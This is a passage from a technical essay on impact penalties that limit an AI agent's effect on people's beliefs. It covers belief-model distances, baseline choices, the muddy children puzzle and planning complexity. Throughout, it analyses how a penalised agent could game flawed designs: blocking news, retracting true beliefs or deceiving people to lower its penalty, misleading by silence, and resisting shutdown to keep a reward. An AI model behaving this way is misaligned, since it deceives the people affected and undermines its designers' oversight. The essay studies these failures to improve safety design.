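- *Matching depth* finds how deep the two models match and subtracts this from the greatest possible depth.
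- *Tolerance* is the smallest number e such that the models match when paired worlds may differ on up to e facts.
- *Tolerance by depth* calculates the tolerance needed at each depth and adds the results, discounting deeper levels.
- *Tree distance* unfolds each model into a tree of beliefs about beliefs, pairs up the branches as cheaply as possible, and adds the discounted differences.
- *World sets (drastic)* compares the sets of worlds people can reach at each depth, and counts only whether worlds are the same or different.
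- *World sets (Hausdorff)* does the same but counts the facts on which the worst-matched world differs from its nearest counterpart.

They also proposed three further properties for a good distance. D5 requires a change at a world near the actual one to count for more than a change at a world further away. D6 requires that different changes to the same world can count differently. D7 requires a larger change in the facts at a world to give a larger distance.

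Matching depth satisfies D5 but not D6 or D7, and tolerance satisfies D6 and D7 but not D5. Tolerance by depth, tree distance and the Hausdorff version of world sets satisfy all three if the discount is steep enough. The drastic version satisfies only D5, again if the discount is steep enough.

Caridroit and colleagues applied the six distances to four models with two people and four facts. Compared with M1, M2 changes one fact in what each person believes. M3 changes all four facts at a single world two steps from the actual one, which affects only beliefs about beliefs. M4 changes one fact at each of three such worlds. They used a discount factor of 1/2, which is not steep enough to guarantee D5 for every distance.

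| Distance | M1–M2 | M1–M3 | M1–M4 | M2–M3 | M2–M4 | M3–M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching depth | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Tolerance | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tolerance by depth | 0.938 | 1.750 | 0.438 | 2.250 | 0.938 | 1.312 |
| Tree distance | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| World sets (drastic) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.469 | 0.625 | 0.969 | 0.469 |
| World sets (Hausdorff) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.719 |

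Suppose M1 is the baseline and an agent can complete its task only by bringing about M2 or M3. With tolerance, the penalty is 1 for M2 and 4 for M3, so the agent chooses M2, which slightly changes what two people believe about the world. With tree distance, the penalty is 2.5 for M2 and 1 for M3, so it chooses M3, which completely changes a belief about a belief. Caridroit and colleagues also proved that none of the six distances refines another, so a designer cannot choose between them by picking the most precise one.

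Some of these distances also stop increasing once one change is large enough. In another example, three people have different beliefs about two facts and are partly mistaken about one another's beliefs. They then receive news that changes what they believe about the facts. In one possible outcome, their beliefs about one another stay the same, while in another, all three believe the same thing and believe that they agree. Matching depth and the two tolerance measures rate these outcomes as equally far from the start. The actual facts have changed in both, so matching depth doesn't count any differences further away. One person's beliefs have also changed on both facts, so the tolerance is already at its maximum. An agent penalised in this way could rewrite what people believe about one another without any extra penalty, much as a crude measure of physical impact lets an agent that has broken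 one vase break a hundred. Tree distance and the Hausdorff version of world sets correctly rate the outcome that leaves those beliefs alone as closer to the start.

### Distances between sets of possibilities

Comparing one person's knowledge is simpler because an S5 model can be just a set of possible worlds with one marked as actual. The main task is then to measure the distance between two sets. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any world in either set to the nearest world in the other. The *injection distance* pairs worlds one to one to minimize the total distance between them, then adds the total number of facts once for each unpaired world. The *sum distance* adds up the distance from every world in each set to the nearest world in the other.

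Suppose Ana knows that p and q are both true, and an agent makes her less certain.

| What Ana considers possible afterwards | Hausdorff | Injection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, q), (p, ¬q) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (p, q), (¬p, ¬q) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the first row she doubts only q, and in the third she doubts both facts. The Hausdorff distance is the same for both, so the additional doubt doesn't increase it. The injection distance adds 2 for each new possibility, however similar it is to what she knew. Only the sum distance reflects both the number of new possibilities and how far they are from the old one.

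Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues reached a similar ranking by asking which distance gives the best revisions. They added three postulates to those of AGM:

- M1: someone who learns that a belief is false should still treat it as something that could have been true, if the news allows this.
- M2: learning only that something is possible should leave compatible beliefs in place.
- M3: what someone considered possible should remain possible, if this is compatible with the news.

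All three distances lead to revisions that satisfy M1, but only the sum distance also satisfies M2 and M3.

The sum distance can break the triangle inequality, which is a drawback for penalties. Suppose Ana is certain that three facts are all false, and the agent wants her to believe that at least two are true, without knowing which. The direct change has a distance of 11. Convincing her that all three are true has a distance of 6, and then making her less certain adds 3, for a total of 9. An agent penalized for each step separately would therefore reduce its penalty by 2 if it first made her certain of something stronger than it wanted her to believe. A designer could prevent this by comparing only the final state with the baseline.

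The two groups also disagree about how much weight to give the actual world. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues compare the sets of possibilities first and use the actual facts only to break ties. Caridroit and colleagues' D5 gives the most weight to the actual facts, because the actual world is zero steps away from itself. Under D5, switching on a light would count for more than giving somebody a false belief about whether it was on. If a designer already penalises physical changes separately, the agent would be penalised twice for the light. For a penalty on beliefs, Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues' approach is more suitable in this respect.

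### Choosing the formulas and weights

Weighted lists cannot settle these disagreements, because the designer can choose a list that ranks the outcomes in any order. Klein and Rendsvig proved that for any finite set of belief states and any metric on them, some descriptor and weights reproduce that metric, apart from a constant added to every distance between different states.

Giving every formula the same weight makes the distance useless, because any two different belief states end up equally far apart. With one fact and two people, there are 18 combinations of facts and depth-one beliefs, because p is true or false and each person believes p, believes ¬p or is undecided. Up to logical equivalence, a formula of depth one or less is determined by the combinations in which it is true, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such formulas. Any two combinations differ on exactly half of them. The announcement,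 the private message and the lie would all be at the same distance from silence. Choosing formulas at random has the same problem, because a random formula has an even chance of separating any two combinations. Attainable utility preservation worked with random reward functions in small grid worlds, but that success does not carry over to random formulas about beliefs.

Someone therefore has to decide which beliefs matter. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, expect this to depend on the domain. In their experiments, they gave each automatically generated preference a weight of 1. This is less arbitrary than weighting all formulas equally, because the generated preferences cover only simple beliefs about basic facts. But it still gives a belief about a trivial fact the same weight as one about a danger. Klassen and colleagues suggest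 that many interesting preferences involve little nesting, which would keep the list short.

Comparing belief states on a short list of formulas can miss differences between them. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, compare belief states only by what each person believes about the facts. A pointed Kripke model makes every formula either true or false, so the formulas true in one model can all be true in another only if the two sets are identical. They therefore have to leave some formulas out to say that one person has gained beliefs and lost none. In one of their examples, two models count as equal although people's beliefs about one another differ. This is harmless for stating revision postulates, but an agent could exploit it in a penalty by changing people's beliefs about one another without being penalized.

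The eight-formula list has the same kind of gap. With B_Ana p exempt, it assigns no penalty for telling Ana p, whether in secret or in front of Ben. Suppose Ben will stop to ask Ana about the conversation if he sees it, which would delay the agent. The agent will then tell her in secret, because Ben's false belief about Ana keeps him from asking. Adding a formula for that false belief would close this gap, but similar gaps would remain at greater depths and for other facts.

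A representative descriptor has no such gaps, but its weights must have a finite sum. This means that for any reward, however small, an agent could change its beliefs about all but finitely many of the formulas and incur a combined penalty smaller than the reward. The total weight also limits the penalty, so a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for any change of belief.

Klein and Rendsvig's construction can also include conditional beliefs, since it requires only a countable list of statements that are true or false in each model. The lie to Ben that exactly one door is open leaves his current beliefs unchanged, but the designer could penalise it by adding "Ben would believe that the south door is closed if he learned that the north door was open" to the list. To calculate the penalty, however, the agent would need to know Ben's plausibility order.

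## Choosing the baseline

In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, the distances for the four actions were measured from silence, which left everyone's beliefs as they were at the start. Usually beliefs change even when the agent does nothing, because people keep learning from other sources. Suppose Ana and Ben are again undecided about p, which is true, and a newsletter will announce p to both of them at step 2. On the eight-formula list, the distance between their starting state and the state that follows if the agent does nothing is now 3. The designer has to decide which of these two states the agent should stay close to.

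### The starting state

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that stays silent scores 3 at step 2, because the newsletter has made B_Ana p, B_Ben p and two nested beliefs true. An agent that blocks the newsletter scores 0. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to keep people as ignorant as they were at the start. Krakovna and colleagues called this *interference*, where an agent prevents changes that would have happened anyway because they count as impact relative to the baseline.

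A 2018 experiment demonstrated this interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carried a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person ate the dish if it reached the end. The agent earned a reward of 50 for getting to a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it pushed the dish off the belt on the way. On a scale from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability or attainable utility and the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0 because the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. A cruder penalty, based on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, did not cause interference, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no influence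 on the agent's choices.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave a formal test for interference incentives. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effects term, and compares every policy with a default such as doing nothing. If some policy does better than the default, there is an interference incentive. The newsletter example has one, since blocking gets a penalty of 0 and doing nothing gets a penalty of 3.

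The starting state works well as a baseline when the agent is the only source of change, which is almost never true of beliefs. The cap that Klassen and colleagues suggest for their kitchen robot also refers to the starting state, so it has a milder form of the same problem. If a flatmate moves the dishes and the human's prospects fall, the robot gets more reward by moving them back, even though it didn't cause the change.

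### Inaction from the start

The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The newsletter reaches Ana and Ben in this baseline too, so silence scores 0 and blocking scores 3. In a deterministic environment, this baseline never creates an interference incentive, because an agent that does nothing always scores 0 and a distance is never negative. Krakovna and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their own measure.

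Chance events complicate this. Suppose the newsletter goes out with probability 1/4, and the agent's world model simulates the actual outcome and the baseline separately. If the agent stays silent, the probability that the newsletter goes out in exactly one of the two simulations is 3/8, so the average score is 1.125. If the agent blocks the newsletter, the simulations differ only when it goes out in the baseline. The average score is then only 0.75, so the agent again does better by blocking. Lindner and colleagues recommend a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, which compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories. Under this proposal, silence scores 0 because it leaves the probability that Ana and Ben learn p at 1/4. Blocking still scores 0.75. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

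Inaction from the start has a different drawback, called *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the wanted result of its task to return to the baseline. Suppose there is no newsletter and the agent earns a reward for telling Ana p in private. Afterwards the actual state is at distance 1 from the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step. It can reduce the distance to 0 by talking Ana out of believing p, for example by pretending that it made a mistake.

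Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting with another conveyor belt. A vase would break if it reached the end, and the agent got a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an agent that has saved it keeps losing reward for the difference. Over an episode of 20 steps, several agents learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back. Deviation measures that counted gains as well as losses always led to offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt was itself a change. A version of relative reachability that counted only losses, and ignored how long it takes to reach a state, did not lead to offsetting, because it did not penalize taking the vase off.

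The eight-formula list counts changes in both directions, so the vase results suggest that it would cause offsetting. Exempting B_Ana p removes the agent's reason to deceive Ana, but the agent still has a reason to undo by-products. If it informs her by announcing p to both Ana and Ben, it incurs a total penalty of 2 for the changes to Ben's belief and the two nested beliefs. It can reduce this to 1 by privately persuading Ben that p is doubtful, which deprives him of a true belief and benefits nobody.

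News also spreads. Suppose the agent tells Ana p in private and she will tell Ben when they meet. With B_Ana p exempt, the penalty for the message is 0 until they meet and 2 afterwards, so the agent has a reason to ask Ana not to tell Ben. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere with what people would have done without the agent, but not with what they do in response to the agent. Naiff and Goel add that undoing a change long afterwards can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. If Ana has sold her car because she believed p, she is worse off when the agent retracts the news than if she had never heard it.

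### Stepwise inaction and rollouts

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the present step, given everything it has done so far. Once Ana believes p, she also believes it in the baseline, so talking her out of it adds another 1 to the penalty. The total penalty for returning her to where she began is 2, so the agent has no reason to retract. In the vase experiment, every measure performed well with this baseline.

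In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent deletes the newsletter from the mailing queue at step 1, nobody's beliefs differ from the baseline at that moment. By step 2, the newsletter's absence is part of the baseline. The solution is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing more. The agent makes one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline, then compares them step by step. Applied to belief states, one of the formulas from Krakovna and colleagues becomes

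(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · d(Mₜ₊ₖ; M′ₜ₊ₖ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Mₜ₊ₖ and M′ₜ₊ₖ are the belief states k steps into the two rollouts, and the discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later differences count for less. For the deleted newsletter, the distance is 0 at first and 3 from the next step on, so with γ = 0.9 the penalty is 2.7. The original version of attainable utility preservation compared the rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but leaves out anything that happens afterward.

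Rollouts also remove the agent's reason to stop Ana from talking to Ben. The agent incurs the penalty for Ben's new beliefs when it tells Ana. After that, their conversation is part of the baseline, so preventing it would add a further penalty.

For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to repair damage that it has already set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) illustrates this with a car on a straight road. When the agent accelerates, the car in the rollout runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, and the agent receives the penalty immediately. From then on, the collision is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, whereas braking would count as a new impact.

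An assistant that schedules a mailing faces the same problem. Suppose it queues an announcement of p to Ana and Ben and, ignoring the discount, incurs a penalty of 3. Before the mailing goes out, it discovers that p is false. Cancelling adds another 3, because Ana and Ben would come to believe p if the assistant did nothing more, so it gets a lower penalty by letting the false announcement go out. If the baseline were inaction from the start, cancelling would bring the penalty back to 0.

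False beliefs about other people's beliefs can persist in the same way. After the secret message to Ana, Ben wrongly thinks she doesn't believe p, and the agent incurs the surcharge s. Suppose Ben thinks it possible that somebody told her whether p is true, so he could accept a correction. Under stepwise inaction, the agent gains nothing by correcting him, because s was already charged and his mistake is now part of the baseline. Under inaction from the start, correcting him removes s.

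Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers compute the baseline by running the default policy from the start of the episode. To stop the agent from undoing its task, Krakovna suggests giving the task reward at every step in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of a finished task. A continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. If the task is to make Ana believe p, and the agent is rewarded for as long as she does, it has a reason to keep her believing p after p has become false.

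Vika also describes a compromise for tasks that give a reward only on completion. The baseline is inaction from the start, but the starting point moves to the current state whenever the agent receives its reward. After the agent has told Ana p and received its reward, retracting p would incur a penalty of 1. Until then, the agent would still have a reason to undo any by-products.

For beliefs, the choice of measure can solve much of this problem. Suppose the penalty counts only false beliefs that are absent from the baseline. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent can't lower its penalty by talking Ana or Ben out of a true belief, but it can by correcting a false belief that it caused. The loss-only measure avoided offsetting in the vase experiment for a similar reason. Counting only false beliefs does not protect secrets, however, so they need a separate penalty.

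### When silence informs

Using either inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing can cause physical harm. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any point would cause a crash, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. With beliefs, the problem arises even when nothing is moving, because people draw conclusions from silence.

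Suppose p means that a meeting has moved, and Ana expects her assistant to tell her whenever this happens. Ben doesn't know about the arrangement. If p is true and the assistant stays silent, Ana concludes that p is false. This silence has the same action model as the private lie to Ben, with Ana in Ben's place. The actual event is silence although p is true, but Ana believes the assistant is silent because p is false.

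The baseline now contains Ana's false belief. If the assistant tells her the truth, B_Ana p becomes true and B_Ana ¬p becomes false, so the penalty is 2 instead of 1. Misleading her by silence has a penalty of 0, with nothing added for deception, because her false belief is not new. Exempting B_Ana p still leaves a penalty of 1 for removing her false belief, so a designer who wants the assistant to inform her has to exempt both formulas.

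Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference in networks, where a machine can sometimes convey information by not sending a message. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) gives the basic rule. Suppose a reliable sender is certain to send a message if a condition φ is false, and messages arrive within a known time. If no message has arrived by then, the recipient can infer that φ is true. Silence carries information only if a message would have come in other circumstances. For Ana, φ is ¬p. Her reasoning is sound, but the assistant has not done what she relied on it to do.

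If the sender may have failed, the recipient can conclude only that φ is true or that something has gone wrong. If Ana thinks the assistant may have crashed, silence leaves her undecided about p, and telling her the truth scores 1 again. If she thinks a crash is possible but less plausible than an unmoved meeting, she still believes ¬p and the score is 2. So the penalty for the same true sentence depends on how reliable she thinks the assistant is.

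Goren and Moses also show that silence from several unreliable senders can be conclusive. If at most f of them can fail, and at least f + 1 would each have sent a message if φ were false, then silence from all of them establishes φ. Suppose two assistants have each agreed to tell Ana about moved meetings, and she knows that at most one of them can fail. If a meeting moves and both withhold the news, she will be certain that it has not moved. A penalty that compares each assistant's behavior with its own silence is zero for both.

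One possible solution is to redefine "doing nothing". Armstrong and Levinstein defined inaction as the agent never having been switched on, whereas Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. This difference causes the whole problem in Ana's case. Without an assistant, she would not expect a message, so she would be undecided about p. Compared with that baseline, telling her the truth scores 1, and staying silent scores 1 plus the surcharge c for a new false belief.

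*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* models inaction this way, giving the environment a separate rule for how things develop when nobody deploys an agent instead of adding a do-nothing action to the agent's options. But this baseline becomes more speculative the longer people have had the assistant. Ben may once have passed on such news to Ana himself, and stopped because the assistant did it. To calculate the baseline, the designer would have to predict whether he would still be telling her without the assistant.

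### The muddy children

A statement that seems uninformative can also have large effects because of other people's silence. The muddy children puzzle illustrates this. Three children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other two but not herself. All of them reason perfectly and know this about one another. An agent announces, "At least one of you is muddy." After that a bell rings every minute, and any child who knows whether she is muddy raises her hand when it rings.

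Before the announcement there are eight possible worlds, since each of the three children may be muddy or clean. The announcement deletes the world in which all three are clean, which leaves seven. If only one child were muddy, she would see two clean faces and raise her hand at the first bell. Nobody does, so the three worlds with exactly one muddy child disappear and four are left. If exactly two children were muddy, each of those two would see one clean face, work out from the first silence that she was muddy herself, and raise her hand at the second bell. Nobody does, so three more worlds disappear. All three children are muddy in the one world left, so every child now knows that she is muddy.

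Yet every child could already see that at least one of them was muddy, and knew that the others could see this too. The announcement changed only knowledge nested three deep. Before it, the first child could imagine that she was clean. In that case the second child could imagine that both of them were clean, and the third, seeing no mud, could then imagine that nobody was muddy. The announcement ruled out this last step.

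Without the announcement, the children would learn nothing from the silent rounds. No child would know her own state in any of the eight worlds, so nobody would ever raise a hand, and their silence would not eliminate any world.

To see how a penalty treats the announcement, suppose the designer's list contains, for each child, the formula "she knows that she is muddy", with weight 1. It also contains the nested formulas "everyone knows that at least one child is muddy", "everyone knows that everyone knows it", and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, .... The announcement makes the third nested formula and all deeper ones true, and their weights add up to 1/2.

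| | Worlds left with the announcement | Worlds left without it | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the announcement | 7 | 8 | 0.5 |
| After the first silent round | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| After the second silent round | 1 | 8 | 3.5 |

Without rollouts, a stepwise penalty uses only the first row. The agent is idle during the silent rounds, so whatever the children learn then also occurs in the baseline and is not penalized. The gap between the announcement's initial score and its eventual effect grows with the number of children. With ten muddy children, the announcement scores 1/256 at first, but nine silent rounds later all ten know that they are muddy. With a list that stopped at depth two, the announcement would score zero even for three children.

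With rollouts and γ = 0.9, the announcement to three children scores about 2.9. Comparing the rollouts at only one step gives a score of 0.5 if that step is one bell ahead and 3.5 if it is two bells ahead. A baseline of inaction from the start would capture the effect without rollouts, but only if the agent's task was still running when the children worked out the answer.

The rollouts work here because the bell rings whether or not the agent acts. If the agent had to ask the children each time whether they knew, an inaction rollout would contain no further questions. The children in it would never learn anything, and the agent would not be penalised for what it was about to cause. Lindner and colleagues criticise inaction rollouts for a related reason, which is that an agent that jumps has to assume it can't prepare for the landing. They suggest having the rollout follow a different policy,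 such as the agent's current one.

Rollouts can also detect the false statement to Ben that exactly one door is open, which changes none of his current beliefs about the doors. If the world model predicts that somebody will later tell him, truthfully, that the north door is open, the rollouts diverge then. Ben concludes that the south door is closed in the rollout where he heard the false statement, and that it is open in the other, which gives a distance of 2 plus the surcharge c. The agent still needs Ben's plausibility order to make this prediction, but the designer does not have to add conditional beliefs to the list.

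### Fixing what silence means

The children learn from silence because they all know the rule for raising hands. A rule about who may say what, and when, is a *protocol*. Ordinary dynamic epistemic logic has no such rules beyond the preconditions of events, so anyone may announce anything true at any time. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) adds a protocol to the model as a set of permitted sequences of events. The protocol may be the same in every possible world, in which case everyone knows it, or it may vary from world to world. Each new world then consists of an old world and a sequence of events that the protocol permits in that old world.

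With a protocol, a message can convey more than its content. In one of their examples, a listener already knows r and cannot tell whether q is true. The protocol permits announcing r only in the world where q is true. In ordinary public announcement logic, announcing r would delete no worlds and have no impact. Under the protocol, it leaves only the world where q is true, so the listener learns q.

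*Strengthening Gossip Protocols using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (2019) defines knowledge relative to a protocol. An agent knows φ given protocol P if she knows φ assuming it is common knowledge that everyone follows P. In the paper's setting, people each start with one secret and share their secrets by telephone. Under a protocol called Learn New Secrets, people may call only those whose secret they don't yet know, so if Ana calls Ben, he can infer that she didn't already know his. He can't infer this from the call under Any Call, which has no restrictions.

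A designer can use protocols to make silence neutral. According to *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022), a sender that never sends a message at a given time conveys nothing by not sending one then. If everyone knows that an assistant speaks only when somebody asks it something, nobody will infer anything from its silence at other times. Either inaction baseline then gives sensible scores, but the assistant can't warn anyone about a moved meeting. The assistant could instead send Ana a report every morning, even when there is no news. If no report came, she would suspect a breakdown and learn nothing about the meeting. But the designer would have to decide whether "doing nothing" meant sending no report or sending one without news.

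The baseline should be chosen before anyone sees the scores. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices an AI agent's actions roughly as an insurer would, compares each action with a null action written into the contract. This prevents the operator from seeing the price first and then picking whichever null action makes its own action look cheapest. If an assistant had misled Ana by staying silent, its operator would prefer a baseline in which the assistant was idle, but if it had told her the truth, the operator would prefer a baseline without an assistant.

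Protocols help only if people know them and the agent keeps to them. If the protocol requires the assistant to report p but the assistant stays silent, no world in the model fits what happened. The designer then has to add an event that Ana does not consider possible, as in the model of a lie.

### A baseline of accurate belief

A designer could avoid deciding what silence means by comparing people's beliefs with the truth. In this baseline, everyone has correct beliefs about every fact on the list and about one another's beliefs. If Ana expects to hear about p, misleading her by staying silent now scores 4 and telling her the truth scores 2, so the assistant tells her. Experiments with human participants can use a more modest baseline, such as what people believe after reading a card of relevant information.

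In the original example, where nobody learns anything from silence, the accurate state is the one that follows the public announcement of p. The second column of the table gives each outcome's distance from that state. The third column counts only the formulas on which somebody's beliefs are less accurate than they would have been after silence.

| Action | Distance from silence | Distance from accurate belief | Loss of accuracy compared with silence |
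|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Public announcement of p | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Private message to Ana | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Private lie to Ben | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The second column gives the truth and the lie different penalties, but it also gives the agent a penalty of 3 for saying nothing, even though the agent didn't cause anyone's ignorance. Each further fact that Ana and Ben don't know adds another 3. An impact penalty is supposed to limit an agent's influence, but this one gives the agent an incentive to correct people, including by telling guests about their own surprise parties or telling children that the tooth fairy isn't real. The baseline fails the formal test for interference because, with no task at all, announcing p scores better than doing nothing.

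Such a duty can make plans much longer. When Klassen and colleagues gave their planner preferences for true beliefs, its plans grew in all nine test problems. In the largest, with eight agents and eight statements in the goal, the plan went from 7 actions to 32, and the additional actions served only to improve what the agents believed. This follows from the preferences and may suit a teacher, but an agent that is wrong about p would put just as much effort into spreading its mistake.

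When a reader asked whether a baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, Vika replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires someone to supply information about the particular environment, which impact penalties are designed to avoid. A state of accurate belief describes what should happen, so it is a goal rather than a baseline.

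Accuracy can still serve as the measure if inaction remains the baseline, but subtracting the score for inaction from the score for the agent's action is not enough. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that pursues an imperfect objective until it learns the true one. It shows that the agent's best policy maximises a reward that subtracts any shortfall in its ability to pursue other goals, compared with following a default policy from the start. The result holds for every default policy, because the default's contribution is the same whatever the agent does and so cannot affect which policy is best. Likewise, if the penalty is the outcome's distance from accurate belief minus the distance after silence, the second term is constant, and the agent again has the full duty to correct people.

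The penalty therefore has to exclude improvements separately for each formula, as in the third column. Otherwise an agent that secretly told Ana the truth and secretly lied to Ben would incur no penalty, because the total distance from accurate belief would be 3, the same as after silence.

If the baseline is an idle agent, this measure still lets the assistant mislead Ana by silence, because the baseline includes her false belief. If the baseline is instead a world in which nobody ever switched the assistant on, misleading her incurs a penalty of 1 and telling her the truth incurs none. Leaving Ben undecided also incurs no penalty, because he would have been undecided without the assistant.

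## Computing the penalty and planning under it

An agent that plans under a belief penalty has to score sequences of actions and search for one that completes its task with a low score. Scoring always finishes, though it may take a very long time. The search has no general solution, so a designer has to restrict what the agent can do, how far ahead it plans, or the depth of nested beliefs it considers.

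### Scoring a given sequence

To score a sequence of actions, the agent starts from its model of what people believe now and applies the product update once for each action. After each update, it can shrink the model by deleting worlds unreachable from the actual world and merging bisimilar worlds. It then does the same for the baseline and compares the two resulting models on the descriptor's formulas.

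Computing the baseline can take more updates than computing the outcome. Inaction from the start needs only one more sequence of updates, but stepwise inaction needs two rollouts for every step. The rollout formula is also an infinite sum, so the agent has to cut it off. With γ = 0.9, keeping the first 44 terms leaves out less than 1% of the largest possible penalty. A 20-step plan would then need about 1,700 updates for its rollouts, compared with 20 for the plan itself.

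The size of the model matters more than the number of updates. Each new world pairs an old world with an event, so an action with two events can double the number of worlds. Twenty such actions can turn two worlds into 2,097,152.

How far the agent can then shrink the model depends on the actions. If it secretly tells Ana p 20 times, the updates produce 1,048,577 worlds, but only three are reachable from the actual world, and these three form a copy of the model after the first message. If it instead sets 20 switches while Ben watches from too far away to see whether it turns each one on or off, the updates produce 2,097,152 worlds. These all differ in their facts, and Ben considers every one possible, so the agent can't delete or merge any.

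Complexity theorists classify problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows:

- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- *NP* contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- *PSPACE* contains those that need only polynomial memory, though they may take exponential time.
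- *EXPSPACE* allows exponential memory.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem.

Checking a formula about what people believe now is in P. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2013) shows that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the formula is about what they will believe after a series of action models is applied. An algorithm can save memory by computing the new worlds as needed instead of storing the whole model, but it may still take exponential time.

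*On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) shows that model checking remains PSPACE-hard even with two people, S5 models and actions that change no facts. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) shows that checking whether a given plan reaches its goal is PSPACE-hard even if every precondition is about plain facts. These are worst-case results, though. Public announcements never add worlds, so an agent can score any sequence of them in polynomial time.

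The penalty takes more computation when listeners revise their beliefs. Revision is easy if the agent has a complete list of worlds ranked by plausibility, because it only has to find the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true. But 30 facts give more than a billion worlds, so a designer would probably describe people's beliefs with sentences instead. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, studied questions such as whether Ben would believe q if he learned one thing, then another, and so on. These questions are complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. They become PSPACE-complete if they can contain negations, as in "if Ben learned p, would it be false that learning q would convince him of r?" A designer who adds conditional beliefs to the descriptor, to penalise lies that change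 no current belief, may have to answer such questions.

### Why no general planner exists

The *plan existence problem* is to decide whether some sequence of the available actions leads from an initial belief state to one in which a goal formula is true. Finding a plan with a low penalty is at least as hard. The weights on the eight-formula list add up to 6, so no belief state can be further than 6 from the baseline, and every plan that reaches the goal has a final penalty of at most 6. A method that could always find a plan with a penalty of at most 6, or report that none exists, would therefore also solve the plan existence problem. The same argument works for every descriptor whose weights have a finite sum.

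The reverse is also true if the list is finite and the baseline is fixed. Eight formulas have 256 combinations of truth values, each with a known penalty. The designer can therefore write "the task is done and the penalty is at most 2" as one longer goal formula, and a method for solving the plan existence problem will find a plan that meets both conditions. A limit on the final penalty therefore doesn't change whether planning is possible in principle, although the longer goal may make it slower.

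Aucher and Bolander proved that plan existence is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. This is true even with only two agents, S5 models and actions that change no facts. An earlier proof by Bolander and Andersen needed three agents and actions that change facts.

The newer proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with a program and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line of the program adds one to a counter, jumps to another line, subtracts one from a counter (or jumps if the counter is at zero), or halts. Marvin Minsky proved that no procedure can determine, for every such program, whether it will ever halt. Aucher and Bolander translate a program into a planning task as follows:

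- Three chains of worlds lead away from the actual world. The length of one represents the current line of the program, and the lengths of the other two represent the counters.
- Each instruction becomes an action. To add one to a counter, the action pairs a world near the end of the chain with two events, which makes the chain one world longer. To subtract one, it deletes a world from the end.
- The preconditions allow an action to occur only when its line is the current one.
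- The goal formula is true when the first chain has the length that represents "halt".

A plan exists exactly when the program halts, so a procedure that solved every planning task would also solve the halting problem. Aucher and Bolander replace each world in a chain with a group of three worlds to make the proof work in S5, where arrows run in both directions.

An agent can still search by trying every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. This search will eventually find a plan with a low enough penalty if one exists, but otherwise it may never end. So an agent that has found a plan with a penalty of 2 has no general way to rule out a plan with a penalty of 1.

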